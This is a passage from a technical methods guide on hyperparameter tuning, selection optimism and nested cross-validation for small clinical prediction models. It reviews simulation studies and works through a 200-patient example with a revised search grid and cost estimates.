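The formula for equally good networks gives gaps of a similar size. Suppose 30% of the cases are events, the true AUC is 0.75 and the scores have a correlation of 0.8. A holdout set of 100 cases then has an SE of 0.057. The average maximum of 500 standard normals is 3.04, so the excess should be 0.057 × √(1 − 0.8) × 3.04 = 0.077. The same calculation for cross-validation on all 500 cases gives 0.034, clearly below the measured gap. One possible reason is that the SE of a cross-validated AUC is larger than the formula assumes, as Rao and colleagues' results on coin-flip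 labels also suggested.

These measurements also provide a rough check on the running example, which has a smaller cohort and grid. Going from 500 cases to 200 multiplies the SE by about √2.5 = 1.58, and going from 500 configurations to 25 multiplies the average maximum by 1.97/3.04 = 0.65. The two changes almost cancel, so if the correlations and the proportion of events are similar, the investigators should expect a gap of 0.05 to 0.06 with cross-validation. That is larger than the 0.035 the formula gave, but close to the 0.053 it gives if the SE is 50% larger.

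### How much performance the searches lost

Schneider and colleagues focused more on whether tuning chose the wrong configuration. Their overall figures exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved test performance by more than 0.001, where the choice of configuration hardly matters. Of the remaining runs, about 60% showed no overtuning, and about 10% ended with a model worse than the first.

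Overtuning varied widely across the seven collections behind these figures. One collection, of networks with two hidden layers predicting continuous outcomes, had almost none. In the collection from Nagler and colleagues, the most relevant one here, more than half of the runs had some overtuning, and more than 15% ended with a worse model than the first one tried. Longer searches were more likely to end in overtuning, although the increase levelled off.

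Schneider and colleagues also fitted a regression to the selection loss. For a neural network chosen by AUC with 500 cases, the coefficients add up to a loss of 0.035 with one holdout set and 0.029 with 5-fold cross-validation. This is a little over half the optimism, similar to the result of the earlier calculation with two networks. The loss was larger for the neural network than for the other three learning methods.

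The true losses are probably somewhat smaller. In this analysis the "best" configuration is the one with the highest test AUC, and the highest of 500 test AUCs is partly due to luck, even with 5,000 test cases. Under the same assumptions as before, that luck could account for up to 0.01 of the apparent loss.

It is less clear whether a longer search also widens the gap between validation and test performance. According to a review by Schneider and colleagues, Fabris and Freitas found no relation between search length and this gap in 17 datasets, but Schröder and colleagues, using 64 datasets, found a relation for searches that used earlier results to propose new configurations. The average maximum grows so slowly with the number of configurations that a small study could easily miss the effect.

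### Small samples of medical images

Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, compared a holdout set with cross-validation on medical images, including samples smaller than the cohort in the running example. The two tasks were to recognise pneumonia on chest radiographs (present in 23% of images) and to distinguish malignant and premalignant skin lesions (19.5%) from benign ones. Buturović drew samples of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 images and kept 21,348 radiographs and 2,003 skin images for testing.

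Each search tried 50 configurations, using the results of earlier ones to propose the next, and chose the one with the highest validation AUC. Buturović then retrained that configuration on the whole sample. Each combination of task, network, sample size and validation design had 25 runs, with five random seeds for each of five different samples. The networks were standard ones pretrained on ordinary photographs, and their size was fixed. The search varied the learning rate, the dropout rate, the number of epochs, the random alterations to training images and several other settings. The experiment therefore concerns tuning in general, and its results may not apply exactly to a grid of network sizes.

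Buturović measured the absolute difference between the selected model's validation AUC and its test AUC. The table shows how much smaller this difference was, on average, with 5-fold cross-validation than with one fixed holdout set.

| Images in the sample | Radiographs, convolutional network | Radiographs, transformer | Skin lesions, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
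| 300 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| 3,000 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.017 |

Cross-validation performed better in all twelve comparisons, and it also outperformed a holdout set redrawn for every configuration. The least certain result was for the convolutional network with 300 radiographs, where the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.008. Cross-validation took about five times as much computation, because Buturović kept the number of configurations the same.

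These reductions reflect less noise as well as less optimism, because Buturović's measure averages the absolute size of the errors. Errors of +0.10 and −0.10 average to 0.10 in this measure but cancel in an estimate of optimism. To estimate roughly how much noise could contribute, suppose investigators with 100 images trained only one network, so there was no selection. Their holdout set would have 20 images, about 5 of them events, and at a true AUC of 0.75 the SE of the estimated AUC would be 0.14. If the error were normally distributed, its average absolute size would be 0.8 SE, or 0.11. With cross-validation on all 100 images, the average absolute error would be 0.05.

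Noise alone would therefore give cross-validation an advantage of about 0.06 with 100 images, roughly half of what Buturović found. With 3,000 images, it would give an advantage of about 0.01, most of the measured reduction. The experiment is good evidence that cross-validation gives a more reliable AUC in small medical samples, but much weaker evidence about how much the winning AUC is inflated.

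Cross-validation gave more reliable estimates than the fixed holdout set but seldom produced better models. On skin lesions, the two methods' test AUCs differed by at most 0.007 on average at any sample size. With 100 radiographs, cross-validation raised the convolutional network's test AUC by 0.051 (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.088) and the transformer's by 0.058, although the transformer's interval included zero (−0.021 to 0.138). With 1,000 or more radiographs, neither network gained more than 0.005. The noise in a holdout set of 200 images made the reported AUC less accurate but seldom led to a noticeably worse choice of settings, perhaps because many settings worked about equally well.

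Buturović also repeated the comparison on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs in 200 classes. The validation AUC was almost exactly right under every design, even with only 2,000 images. This score was the average of 200 AUCs, one for each class, so much of the noise presumably averaged out. A clinical study with a single yes-or-no outcome has only one AUC and doesn't benefit from this averaging.

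### Older experiments on data with nothing to predict

Varma and Simon had measured the bias on pure noise twenty years earlier. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples split equally between two classes and 6,000 artificial gene measurements unrelated to the classes. They tuned two classifiers, shrunken centroids and a support vector machine (SVM). Shrunken centroids assigns a sample to the class with the more similar average profile, and one setting controls how many genes it uses. The SVM draws a boundary between the classes, and they tuned two of its settings on a grid. For the SVM, they chose the genes again each time they left out a sample, so gene selection caused no leakage.

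On 20,000 new samples, the selected classifiers had an error rate of 50%, as expected for pure noise. But their cross-validated error rates on the 40-sample datasets averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the SVM, or 12.2 and 8.3 percentage points too low. According to the paper's results table, the cross-validated error was below 30%, and so more than 20 points too low, on 18.5% of the datasets for shrunken centroids and 22.2% for the SVM (the abstract gives 38% of datasets for the SVM).

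Varma and Simon then repeated the whole tuning procedure without the sample to be predicted, as in nested cross-validation, and the optimism disappeared. For shrunken centroids on noise, the nested error estimate averaged 54.2%, against a true error of 50.0%. They tested nesting for the SVM on data with a real signal, in which 10 of the 6,000 genes differed between the classes. The error estimate there was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%.

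Both nested estimates were slightly too pessimistic. Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That could explain part of the SVM result, but not the result on noise, where the true error is 50% regardless of sample size. A likelier cause is leaving out one sample at a time. When a sample is left out, its class has 19 training samples and the other has 20, and the average profile of its class moves slightly away from it. Both changes make a wrong prediction a little more likely.

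### Tuning one method or choosing among many

Artificial noise lacks the structure of real measurements, so *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (Boulesteix and Strobl, 2009) used two real gene-expression datasets, with 62 colon samples and 102 prostate samples, and shuffled the labels for cancer and normal tissue. Shuffling destroys any link between genes and disease but preserves the correlations among the genes. Boulesteix and Strobl tried 124 classifiers on each of 20 shuffled versions, scored them by 5-fold cross-validation, and recorded the lowest error rate. The classifiers combined ten methods with different numbers of genes, ways of choosing the genes, and settings.

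For the colon data, the median of the lowest error rates was 31%, compared with a median of 43% over all classifiers and all shuffles. For the prostate data, the medians were 41% and 52%. Reporting only the best classifier therefore made useless predictors look 12 percentage points better on the colon data, and 11 points better on the prostate data, than they did with a typical classifier.

Boulesteix and Strobl also separated the effect of tuning from that of choosing a method. When they fixed the number of genes and how they were selected, the lowest error rate across the ten methods and their few remaining settings was 34% in the colon data and 46% in the prostate data. When they let the number of genes and the selection method vary too, it fell to 31% and 41%. Choosing among methods therefore produced most of the bias, especially in the colon data.

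This fits the formula. Different methods tend to make different mistakes, so their scores are less correlated than those of several versions of one method, and the highest score can exceed the rest by more. Varying only the size of one kind of network should therefore produce less optimism than comparing the same number of unrelated methods. A team loses this advantage if it also compares its networks with random forests and SVMs and reports whichever scores highest.

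Tuning a single method could still lower the measured error considerably. For nearest neighbours, which classifies a sample by the most similar samples in the training data, the median error in the colon data was 45% over all 45 versions and 33% for the best one. The error fell less for neural networks with one hidden layer, from 36% to 34% in the colon data and from 52% to 46% in the prostate data. Their 15 versions differed only in the genes they used, not in network size.

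The network probably learned to do little more than call every sample a tumour, which may also explain the small change in the colon data. Since 40 of the 62 samples were tumours, calling them all tumours gives an error rate of 35%. The network's error rate was 34% to 37% with the real labels and about the same with shuffled ones. If all versions of a classifier give the same answers, choosing among them cannot inflate the reported performance.

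Boulesteix and Strobl also found that selecting the best result can hide how much a small sample hurts performance. Using the real labels, they drew subsamples containing 60% to 95% of each dataset. The lowest error rate stayed at about 12% to 13% for colon and 5% to 6% for prostate, whatever the subsample size. They explain that with fewer samples each classifier became worse, but the error estimates also became noisier, which lowered the minimum, and the two effects happened to balance.

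### When tuning adds little

Tuning can also inflate the result very little. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, noticed in a survey that smaller autism studies reported higher accuracy, so they ran simulations to find out which step of model building inflates results the most. Each simulated dataset had 50 predictors of pure noise and 20 to 1,000 samples in two equal classes. The procedure first selected a subset of the predictors and then tuned a classifier, either an SVM with a grid of 49 settings or a logistic regression with 20.

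When they selected predictors and tuned the classifier on all the samples before cross-validation, accuracy was well above 50%, and still above 50% with 1,000 samples. Most of that inflation came from selecting predictors on all the samples, which is leakage. When they selected predictors this way but tuned the classifier correctly, accuracy was significantly above chance at every sample size. When they selected predictors correctly but tuned on all the samples, accuracy was above chance at 56% of the sample sizes for the SVM and 2% for logistic regression. A significance test at the 5% level would put about 2.5% of sample sizes above chance by luck, so tuning had no detectable effect on logistic regression.

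These percentages show the share of sample sizes with a detectable excess, not how large the excess was. With 50 datasets at each size, a small excess could go undetected. The result is still evidence that selection optimism can be negligible, and it agrees with Cawley and Talbot's finding of mostly small differences for a stable classifier with two settings.

The reason is probably also the same. Neighbouring settings of a logistic regression give nearly the same predictions, whereas an SVM's boundary can change much more. Consistent with this, enlarging the SVM's grid from 2 × 2 to 20 × 20 settings raised the inflated accuracy in samples of 100, but enlarging the logistic regression's grid made no difference.

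Neural networks of different sizes, each with its own random start, are probably more like the SVM in this respect. In Nagler and colleagues' runs, the gap was 0.017 larger for the neural network than for penalised logistic regression. Vabalas and colleagues also caution that their procedure relied heavily on selecting predictors, and they expect tuning to contribute more in studies that don't. The running example is such a study, with 20 predictors fixed in advance and a grid of 25 networks.

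When Vabalas and colleagues then made 10 of the 50 predictors truly related to the classes, the difference between the incorrect and nested estimates shrank at every sample size. Experiments on pure noise thus tend to overstate the bias in a study whose predictors are related to the outcome. One reason is that, under the formula, the SE of an AUC falls slightly as the true AUC rises.

*The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) reports much larger effects. In its experiment on recognising emotions, tuning on the training and test data together raised accuracy by 21 to 22 percentage points over tuning on the training data alone. On a second dataset, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 77.6%. Some of these increases may come from leakage rather than from picking the best score, because the tuning used the test data as well as the training data.

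### Why error rates do not convert directly to AUCs

The experiments on noise all measured error rates or accuracy, and a bias of 12 percentage points in the error rate is not equivalent to a bias of 0.12 in the AUC, partly because the two measures have different baselines. An uninformative model has an AUC of 0.5 in any population, but its error rate depends on how common the outcome is. In the running example, a model that predicts no event for every patient is right for 70% of them and has an AUC of 0.5. In the shuffled colon data, an error rate of 31% is well below 50% but only slightly below the 35% from calling every sample a tumour.

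Accuracy and AUC also differ in how noisy they are. Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each patient falls, whereas AUC depends on how patients with events rank against those without. In a validation set of 40 patients with 12 events, a true accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 6.8 percentage points, and a true AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.091, which is a third larger. The correlation between configurations also depends on which metric is used. Two networks can classify all 40 patients identically, and so have the same accuracy, while ranking them quite differently.

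Error rate and AUC are on different scales, even in an ideal case. Suppose a model's scores follow normal distributions with the same spread in two equally common classes. An error rate of 37.8%, the average that Varma and Simon found for shrunken centroids, then corresponds to an AUC of 0.67, and the bias of 12 percentage points becomes a bias of 0.17 in AUC. But choosing the classifier by AUC would not necessarily have produced an average of 0.67, because the search would have picked different classifiers, ones that chance had favored on AUC rather than on error rate.

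Nagler and colleagues scored the same fitted models on both accuracy and AUC in the 14,400 runs, so the two can be compared directly. For a neural network with 500 cases and 5-fold cross-validation, the coefficients from Schneider and colleagues add up to a gap of 0.027 for accuracy and 0.049 for AUC. For penalised logistic regression, they add up to 0.010 and 0.031. So although Vabalas and colleagues found almost no inflation in the accuracy of a tuned logistic regression, its AUC could still have been noticeably inflated.

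## Setting the grid and the rule for choosing from it

Investigators control much of the optimism before training, when they decide how many networks to compare, how much the networks differ and which score to use to choose one. They can also avoid the optimism that comes from selection by fixing one network in advance.

### Whether to search over size at all

The smallest possible network has no hidden layer, so its output neuron receives the 20 predictors directly. This makes it a logistic regression, which therefore belongs in the grid as one of the sizes.

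Investigators can also restrain a larger network without changing its size, by using weight decay. Training then minimises

misfit on the training patients + λ × sum of the squared weights

where λ is a number set before training. A larger λ keeps the weights closer to zero, so a network with 221 weights can behave like a much simpler model. With no hidden layer, weight decay gives ridge regression, a standard method in clinical research.

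A team could therefore fix one hidden layer of 10 neurons and vary only λ. Scores for nearby values of λ are so highly correlated (r close to 1) that the search adds little optimism. The team would lose some true AUC if a larger network were better, but it could seldom detect that difference in a cohort with 60 events.

### Pretrained models

Investigators who use a pretrained tabular model don't have to choose a network size. The best known is TabPFN, a large neural network that its developers trained once on millions of simulated tables. Investigators give it their whole dataset and a new patient's predictors, and it returns a risk in one pass without adjusting any weights. According to *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), TabPFN outperformed all earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 samples, and in 2.8 seconds it beat a combination of the strongest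 competitors tuned for four hours. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of methods for tabular data, also found that pretrained models outperformed other methods on small datasets, but it excluded datasets with fewer than about 500 training samples.

Results on clinical data are less impressive. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with twelve other methods on twelve clinical tasks. TabPFN had a higher AUC than the best other method on two tasks and a lower one on ten, mostly by less than 0.02. This comparison is slightly unfair to TabPFN, because taking the highest of twelve AUCs biases it upwards. Even the smallest cohort had 788 patients, about four times as many as the example. The paper also lists 21 earlier clinical comparisons, of which seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured other methods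 and seven had mixed results.

*Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease using TabPFN* describes a smaller cohort. With the same 10 predictors and five folds, the mean AUC was 0.822 for TabPFN, 0.787 for a random forest and 0.728 for logistic regression. The standard deviations were between 0.05 and 0.10, so the ranking is uncertain.

The closest match to the running example is a simulation by Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*. Ebrahim knew every simulated patient's true risk, so could measure calibration (how well predicted risks agree with actual risks) directly. In scenarios with 200 patients and 30% events, but only eight predictors, the calibration errors of TabPFN-3.5 and a penalised logistic regression differed by no more than one percentage point of risk. Ebrahim also drew 1,000 designs at random,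 and estimated that each of three pretrained models beat the regression by more than that margin in 25% to 38% of them. These were mostly small samples with many predictors, like the running example with its 200 patients and 20 predictors.

Pretrained models still have settings to choose. One of the three, TabICLv2, has a default setting of 0.9 that makes its predictions more extreme. In samples of 3,000 patients with 10% events, Ebrahim changed it to 1.0, and the share of samples with good calibration rose from 8–13% to 62–71%. A team that tries several settings or several pretrained models and keeps the best is selecting again. For the example, the sensible course is to run one named version at its original settings and report the result, whatever it is.

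### Few sizes, far apart

If the investigators search over size, the simplest way to reduce optimism is to try fewer networks. With 5-fold cross-validation and r = 0.8, the formula for equally good networks gives an excess of 0.035 for 25 configurations, 0.023 for six and 0.010 for two. Sizes that are far apart will probably have less correlated scores, which cancels part of this reduction. If r fell to 0.7, the excess for six configurations would be 0.028.

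Spacing the sizes widely is still worthwhile, because a small cohort has too little data to tell whether a layer of 10 neurons performs better than a layer of 20. If the two perform almost equally well, leaving one out sacrifices almost no performance. Adding further settings to the search does more harm. Nagler and colleagues derived an upper bound on the expected selection loss that grows with the noise in the scores and with the square root of the number of settings tuned.

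The investigators should write down the full list of options before the search, including how they will fill in missing values, scale the predictors and decide when to stop training. Trying such options informally is also tuning, and Sauer and colleagues warn that researchers often neither report it nor allow for it when they evaluate the model. A written list also lets the investigators program the whole search and repeat it exactly.

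Some settings, such as the learning rate, need trial and error before the list is final, and the investigators can do this without using the real outcomes. They keep the 200 patients' predictors, invent a plausible formula for the risk, and simulate outcomes from it. Ebrahim used simulated outcomes on real patients' data to compare models, and the same method would show whether a network trains properly and whether a range of λ is wide enough.

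The investigators also need to train each configuration from several random starts, say five. They can average the five predicted probabilities for each patient and score the result, rather than average the five AUCs. This usually gives a better model as well as a steadier score. *TabM* (2024), which describes a network that makes several predictions for each case, found that these predictions were weak individually but strong when combined. If the investigators score averaged predictions, the final model must also average the predictions of five networks. More starts reduce the noise from training but not the noise from having 60 events.

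### Telling a size effect from noise

Suppose that, in cross-validation, a network with one layer of 10 neurons has an AUC of 0.77 and logistic regression has 0.74, each with an SE of 0.040. The two models share much of their error, so the almost complete overlap of their confidence intervals is misleading. They should be compared using the standard deviation of the difference, as in the earlier example with two networks. At r = 0.8, this is 0.040 × √(2 × 0.2) = 0.025, so the 95% interval for the difference is 0.03 ± 0.05, or −0.02 to 0.08. The network may be better, but these data don't show it. For the interval to exclude zero, the difference would have to be about 0.05, or 0.035 if r were 0.9. With a single validation set of 40 patients and r = 0.8, it would have to be 0.11.

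Investigators can reuse the bootstrap table described earlier for estimating r. In each resample, they subtract one configuration's AUC from the other's, then use the standard deviation of the 2,000 differences in place of the formula. This standard deviation leaves out the variation from retraining, so they should also repeat the comparison with new folds and new random starts.

This calculation is valid for two configurations chosen in advance, but not for the best and worst of a grid. Even if 25 networks were equally good, their highest and lowest cross-validated AUCs would differ by 0.07 on average (the expected range of 25 standard normals, 3.93, times 0.018). AUCs ranging from 0.71 to 0.78 across such a grid are therefore not evidence that network size matters.

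Investigators who have already trained the full grid can instead compare the average AUCs of groups of networks, such as the five with one layer and the five with five layers. If the networks' individual errors were independent, the standard deviation of the difference between these two averages would be 0.011 instead of 0.025. Networks of similar size share some of these errors, so the true value lies between 0.011 and 0.025.

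### AUC or log loss

Choosing by AUC can favour a network that ranks patients well but gives badly wrong probabilities. Log loss is calculated from the probabilities: investigators take minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to each patient's actual outcome, then average over all patients. An event with a predicted risk of 0.70 adds 0.36 to the total, and a non-event with a predicted risk of 0.99 adds 4.61. A lower log loss is better. In the example, giving every patient a risk of 30% scores 0.61, so a network with a higher log loss is worse than no model.

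With log loss, a few confident mistakes can decide which configuration is chosen. One patient without the event who is given a predicted risk of 0.99 raises the average over 200 patients by 0.023, which may be more than the difference between two configurations. Weight decay makes such extreme predictions less common. Schneider and colleagues found that log loss generally led to less overtuning than AUC.

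Choosing by AUC and recalibrating the probabilities afterwards takes more patients than a small study can spare. When Ebrahim developed models on 500 patients and recalibrated them on another 100, calibration became worse. In one scenario, the average error of TabPFN's predicted risks rose from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

Choosing by log loss also makes the reported AUC less optimistic. Under the same assumptions as the excess formula, the excess in AUC is multiplied by the correlation between the networks' individual errors in log loss and in AUC. If that correlation were 0.7, an excess of 0.023 would fall to 0.016. Choosing by AUC is still reasonable when the model will only be used to rank patients, for example to decide who is seen first.

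### Should the smaller network win a close contest?

When several configurations score about the same, many analysts prefer the simplest. In an example from lecture notes on machine learning, a fifth-order polynomial had the lowest validation error, but the fourth to seventh orders were all similar, and Murray and Onken (2019) suggest that one might pick the fourth. The one-standard-error rule formalizes this preference by choosing the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best.

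The best evidence on this rule in clinical prediction comes from Dunias, Van Calster and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of hyperparameter tuning procedures for clinical prediction models*. They simulated cohorts with eight predictors, a true AUC of about 0.75 and 10%, 30% or 50% events. With 30% events, the cohorts had 204, 408 or 816 patients, so the smallest was almost the same size as the running example. They tuned three penalised regressions (ridge, lasso and elastic net) and random forests by minimising the deviance, which is twice the total log loss. They tested each model on 100,000 new patients, with 500 repetitions per scenario.

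Dunias and colleagues compared tuning by 5-fold cross-validation, 10-fold cross-validation, repeated versions of both, and the bootstrap. They also applied the one-standard-error rule to all four kinds of cross-validation. The table shows some of the results for 408 patients with an event rate of 30%. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope above 1 means the predicted risks are too close to the average.

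| Tuning method | Ridge, AUC | Ridge, slope | Lasso, AUC | Lasso, slope | Random forest, AUC | Random forest, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 0.742 | 1.11 | 0.741 | 1.05 | 0.725 | 1.14 |
| 5-fold, repeated 20 times | 0.742 | 1.12 | 0.741 | 1.04 | 0.727 | 1.18 |
| 5-fold, one-standard-error rule | 0.742 | 2.05 | 0.734 | 1.66 | 0.722 | 1.29 |
| Bootstrap | 0.742 | 1.20 | 0.740 | 1.15 | 0.728 | 1.25 |

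The AUCs barely differ, so a team looking only at AUC would miss the damage from the one-standard-error rule. If predictions at the average risk of 30% are correct, ridge regression's slope of 2.05 means that patients with a predicted risk of 40% have an actual risk of about 51%, and those with a predicted risk of 20% have an actual risk of about 12%. The differences between tuning methods were larger in smaller cohorts. Dunias and colleagues recommend ordinary 5-fold or 10-fold cross-validation and found no clear benefit from repeating it. They advise against the one-standard-error rule for models with few predictors.

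The rule does so much harm partly because it uses the SE of a single model's score, which includes luck that all the models share, instead of the smaller standard deviation of the difference between two models' scores. In the example, the SE is 0.040, and the best of 25 equally good networks beats their average by only 0.035. So more than half the grid would typically be within one SE of the best network, and the rule would nearly always choose one of the smallest networks.

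The study did not test neural networks, and the rule may do less harm when used to choose network size. In ridge regression, a "simpler" model has a larger penalty, which pulls every predicted risk towards the average. Removing neurons doesn't do this directly, and may even make an overconfident network less extreme. Random forests, which are also flexible, suffered less from the rule than the penalised regressions did. Dunias and colleagues also developed models on 338 women with ovarian masses and tested them on the rest of a dataset of 5,914. There, the rule raised the random forest's AUC from 0.768 to 0.777 with 5-fold cross-validation and from 0.766 to 0.780 with 10-fold. The calibration slopes were 0.77 (5-fold) and 0.70 (10-fold) without the rule, and 1.32 and 1.35 with it, so both ways of tuning gave poorly calibrated risks. This was only one sample, but it shows that the rule can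 help a flexible model rank patients.

A reasonable compromise is to use different rules for network size and weight decay (λ). The investigators choose the λ with the lowest log loss, because favouring a larger λ would repeat the error that Dunias and colleagues found in ridge regression. They keep the smaller network unless the larger one lowers the log loss by more than one standard deviation of the paired difference. This threshold is a judgement, and its main benefit is a model that is easier to retrain and check.

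### Reducing the noise in the choice

Cross-validation is the most effective way to reduce noise without more patients, as the earlier experiments showed. It also reduces noise more than repeated random splits do for the same computing time. Five random 80/20 splits and 5-fold cross-validation both take five training runs, but the average of the random splits has 1.8 times the variance, according to Nagler and colleagues' large-sample results. Random splits use some patients for validation several times and others never.

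Repeating cross-validation with new folds made little difference in Dunias and colleagues' simulations but reduced both optimism and selection loss in Schneider and colleagues' reanalysis. The difference in models may explain the disagreement. A penalised regression changes smoothly with its penalty, so a slightly wrong choice hardly matters, whereas a neural network's score also depends on its random starting weights and on which patients it trained on. Five repetitions are worth doing for a few small networks because they take little computing time.

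Giving each configuration its own random split may also improve the choice, even though it can inflate the reported AUC. Analysts normally use one split for all configurations so that none is evaluated on easier patients. But if that split happens to favour a group of poor configurations, it raises all their scores together. Separate splits make this less likely but add noise to the comparisons. Nagler and colleagues' theory and simulations suggest that separate splits help when many configurations are about equally good and their errors are not strongly correlated. When the errors are strongly correlated, a shared split raises or lowers all the scores together, so the best configuration remains easy to see and separate splits only add noise.

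In their experiments with AUC, redrawing a single holdout set for each configuration produced final models about as good as those from 5-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the training runs. Redrawing the cross-validation folds had little effect, as the theory predicts, because each patient is still used for validation once. With log loss and small samples, new splits usually made the final model worse. Schneider and colleagues later found that new splits slightly increased overtuning on average but reduced it for a single holdout set scored by AUC. A study that uses cross-validation and log loss on 200 patients should therefore keep the same folds for every configuration.

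Another approach is to choose a network other than the top scorer. *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data* shows why this can work when the validation data contain errors. Suppose 4 of 40 validation patients have the wrong outcome recorded. A network that predicted every true outcome would appear to make four mistakes. A network that appears to make only two must have agreed with at least two of the wrong records, so it is less accurate.

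Ng's algorithm, LOOCVCV, estimates how many candidates a team can compare before picking the best scorer makes the choice worse, and uses that number to decide how far below the top of the ranking to choose. In Ng's experiments it consistently did better than choosing the candidate with the lowest error, but Schneider and colleagues note that it can be too cautious when there is little noise. It also can't be used with AUC, because it needs a score that averages over single patients, or with a planned grid, because it needs candidates drawn at random. If the errors follow the normal model behind the excess formula, and only the scores distinguish the configurations, the top scorer is still the best single guess. Ng's rule is therefore better suited to large random searches than to a short list of networks.

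### A revised grid for the example

| Choice | Original plan | Revised plan | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | 1 to 5 layers of 10 to 200 neurons | No hidden layer, one layer of 10, or two layers of 50 (21, 221 and 3,651 weights) | With 60 events, neighbouring sizes are indistinguishable, and logistic regression provides a baseline |
| Weight decay | None | A weaker and a stronger value for each size, making six configurations | A single value might suit one size better than another |
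| Random starts | One | Five for each network with a hidden layer, with averaged predictions | One lucky start should not decide the winner |
| Validation | One set of 40 patients | 5-fold cross-validation repeated five times, with the same folds for all configurations | This uses all 60 events and keeps the comparisons paired |
| Selection score | AUC | Log loss, with AUC also reported | The model must give usable probabilities |
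| Choice of winner | Highest score | λ by lowest log loss, then the smaller size unless a larger one is clearly better | This avoids excessive shrinkage and doesn't reward tiny differences |

The investigators write this plan down before they compare any networks on the real outcomes. They also run one pretrained model on the same folds and report its results separately. If they later decide to keep whichever model scored higher, the pretrained model counts as a seventh candidate.

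The search takes 550 training runs. The two configurations without a hidden layer are penalised logistic regressions, which have only one best solution whatever the starting weights, so they need 25 runs each. The other four need 125 each. All of the networks are small enough to train on an ordinary computer.

If the investigators chose by AUC, the excess would be 0.023, or 0.034 if the SE is 50% larger than assumed, compared with 0.08 under the original plan. Choosing by log loss should lower it further, but the selected network's cross-validated AUC will still be somewhat too high, so the investigators need a separate estimate to report.

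## Running nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation provides such an estimate by testing the whole search on patients it never used. An outer loop sets aside one fold of patients at a time, and an inner loop runs the complete grid search on the rest. In Varma and Simon's experiments, this removed the optimistic bias from tuning.

### The steps

The safest way to program it is to put every decision that depends on the data into one function, which takes a group of patients and returns a finished model. In the running example, the investigators then proceed as follows:

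1. Divide the 200 patients into five outer folds of 40, each with 12 events.
2. Set one outer fold aside. The other 160 patients, 48 of them events, form the outer training part.
3. Divide the outer training part into five inner folds of 32, each with 9 or 10 events.
4. For every configuration and every inner fold, prepare the data and train a network on the other four inner folds (128 patients), then predict the remaining one.
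5. Choose a configuration from the inner scores, using the rule written down beforehand.
6. Prepare the data afresh and train the chosen configuration on all 160 patients.
7. Predict the 40 patients in the outer fold, once, and calculate the AUC.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for the other four outer folds, and average the five AUCs.
9. Run steps 3 to 6 once more, this time on all 200 patients, to produce the final model.

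Patients in the outer fold must not influence anything that happens before step 7.

| Part of the procedure | What the training patients determine | What happens in the outer fold |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation | A rule for filling in missing values | The same rule fills the gaps, without using the outcome |
| Scaling | The mean and standard deviation of each predictor | The investigators subtract the same mean and divide by the same standard deviation |
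| Predictor selection | The list of predictors to keep | The network receives the same predictors |
| Size search | The configuration | Nothing |
| Early stopping | The number of epochs | Nothing |
| Threshold | The probability above which a patient counts as high-risk | The same threshold classifies the patients |

The first three also have to be redone within each inner training part, or the inner scores will favour the wrong configurations. Steinert, Ruf and colleagues (2024) follow this order in *A refined approach for evaluating small datasets via binary classification*, selecting predictors, scaling them and balancing the classes inside the innermost loop.

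Lewis, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2023), in the guide to the R package *nestedcv*, describe two ways to fill in missing values. The first imputes them separately in the training part and the outer fold. This avoids leakage, but it needs a batch of new patients, and a clinic usually sees one at a time. The second learns an imputation rule from the training part and applies it to the outer fold, which is closer to how doctors would use the model.

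Early stopping is easy to get wrong because training software often asks for "validation data", and an investigator may supply the outer fold. The patients used to decide when training stops must come from the training part. A fifth of an inner training part would contain only seven or eight events, so it is more stable to choose the number of epochs in the inner loop, along with the other settings. This takes no extra training, because investigators can score a single run at several epochs.

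All of a patient's records, such as scans of both eyes or repeated blood tests, must go into the same fold in both loops. Otherwise the network can score well by recognising patients it was trained on. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent cases if the model is meant for new people. They add that repeating the cross-validation can't fix a wrong split and may make the result look stable.

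### Cost and repetition

The original grid of 25 configurations, with one random start each, needs 756 training runs.

| Stage | Calculation | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inner searches | 5 outer folds × 25 configurations × 5 inner folds | 625 |
| Outer refits | 5 outer folds × 1 | 5 |
| Final search | 25 configurations × 5 folds | 125 |
| Final model | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 756 |

At one second per run, this takes about 13 minutes. Repeating the outer loop ten times with new folds takes 10 × 630 = 6,300 runs, and the final search and model bring the total to 6,426 runs, which take just under two hours. The revised plan has only six configurations but uses several random starts and repeated inner folds, so it takes up to 3,330 runs if the outer loop is run once and 28,305 if it is run ten times. Those 28,305 runs would take about eight hours on one processor, and the outer folds can run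 in parallel.

Ten repetitions are worth the extra computing time because the AUC from a single run depends heavily on which patients happen to share a fold. In *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014) ran ordinary 10-fold cross-validation 50 times on the same small sample of births, with about 25 emergency caesareans and 100 other deliveries. The AUC ranged from 0.594 to 0.773, with a standard deviation of 0.042. When they averaged 20 repetitions for each estimate, the standard deviation fell to 0.009. In a second sample, for Down syndrome screening, it fell from 0.035 to 0.008. Both reductions are about what we would expect if the noise from splitting shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions. Ten repetitions would then cut it to about a third.

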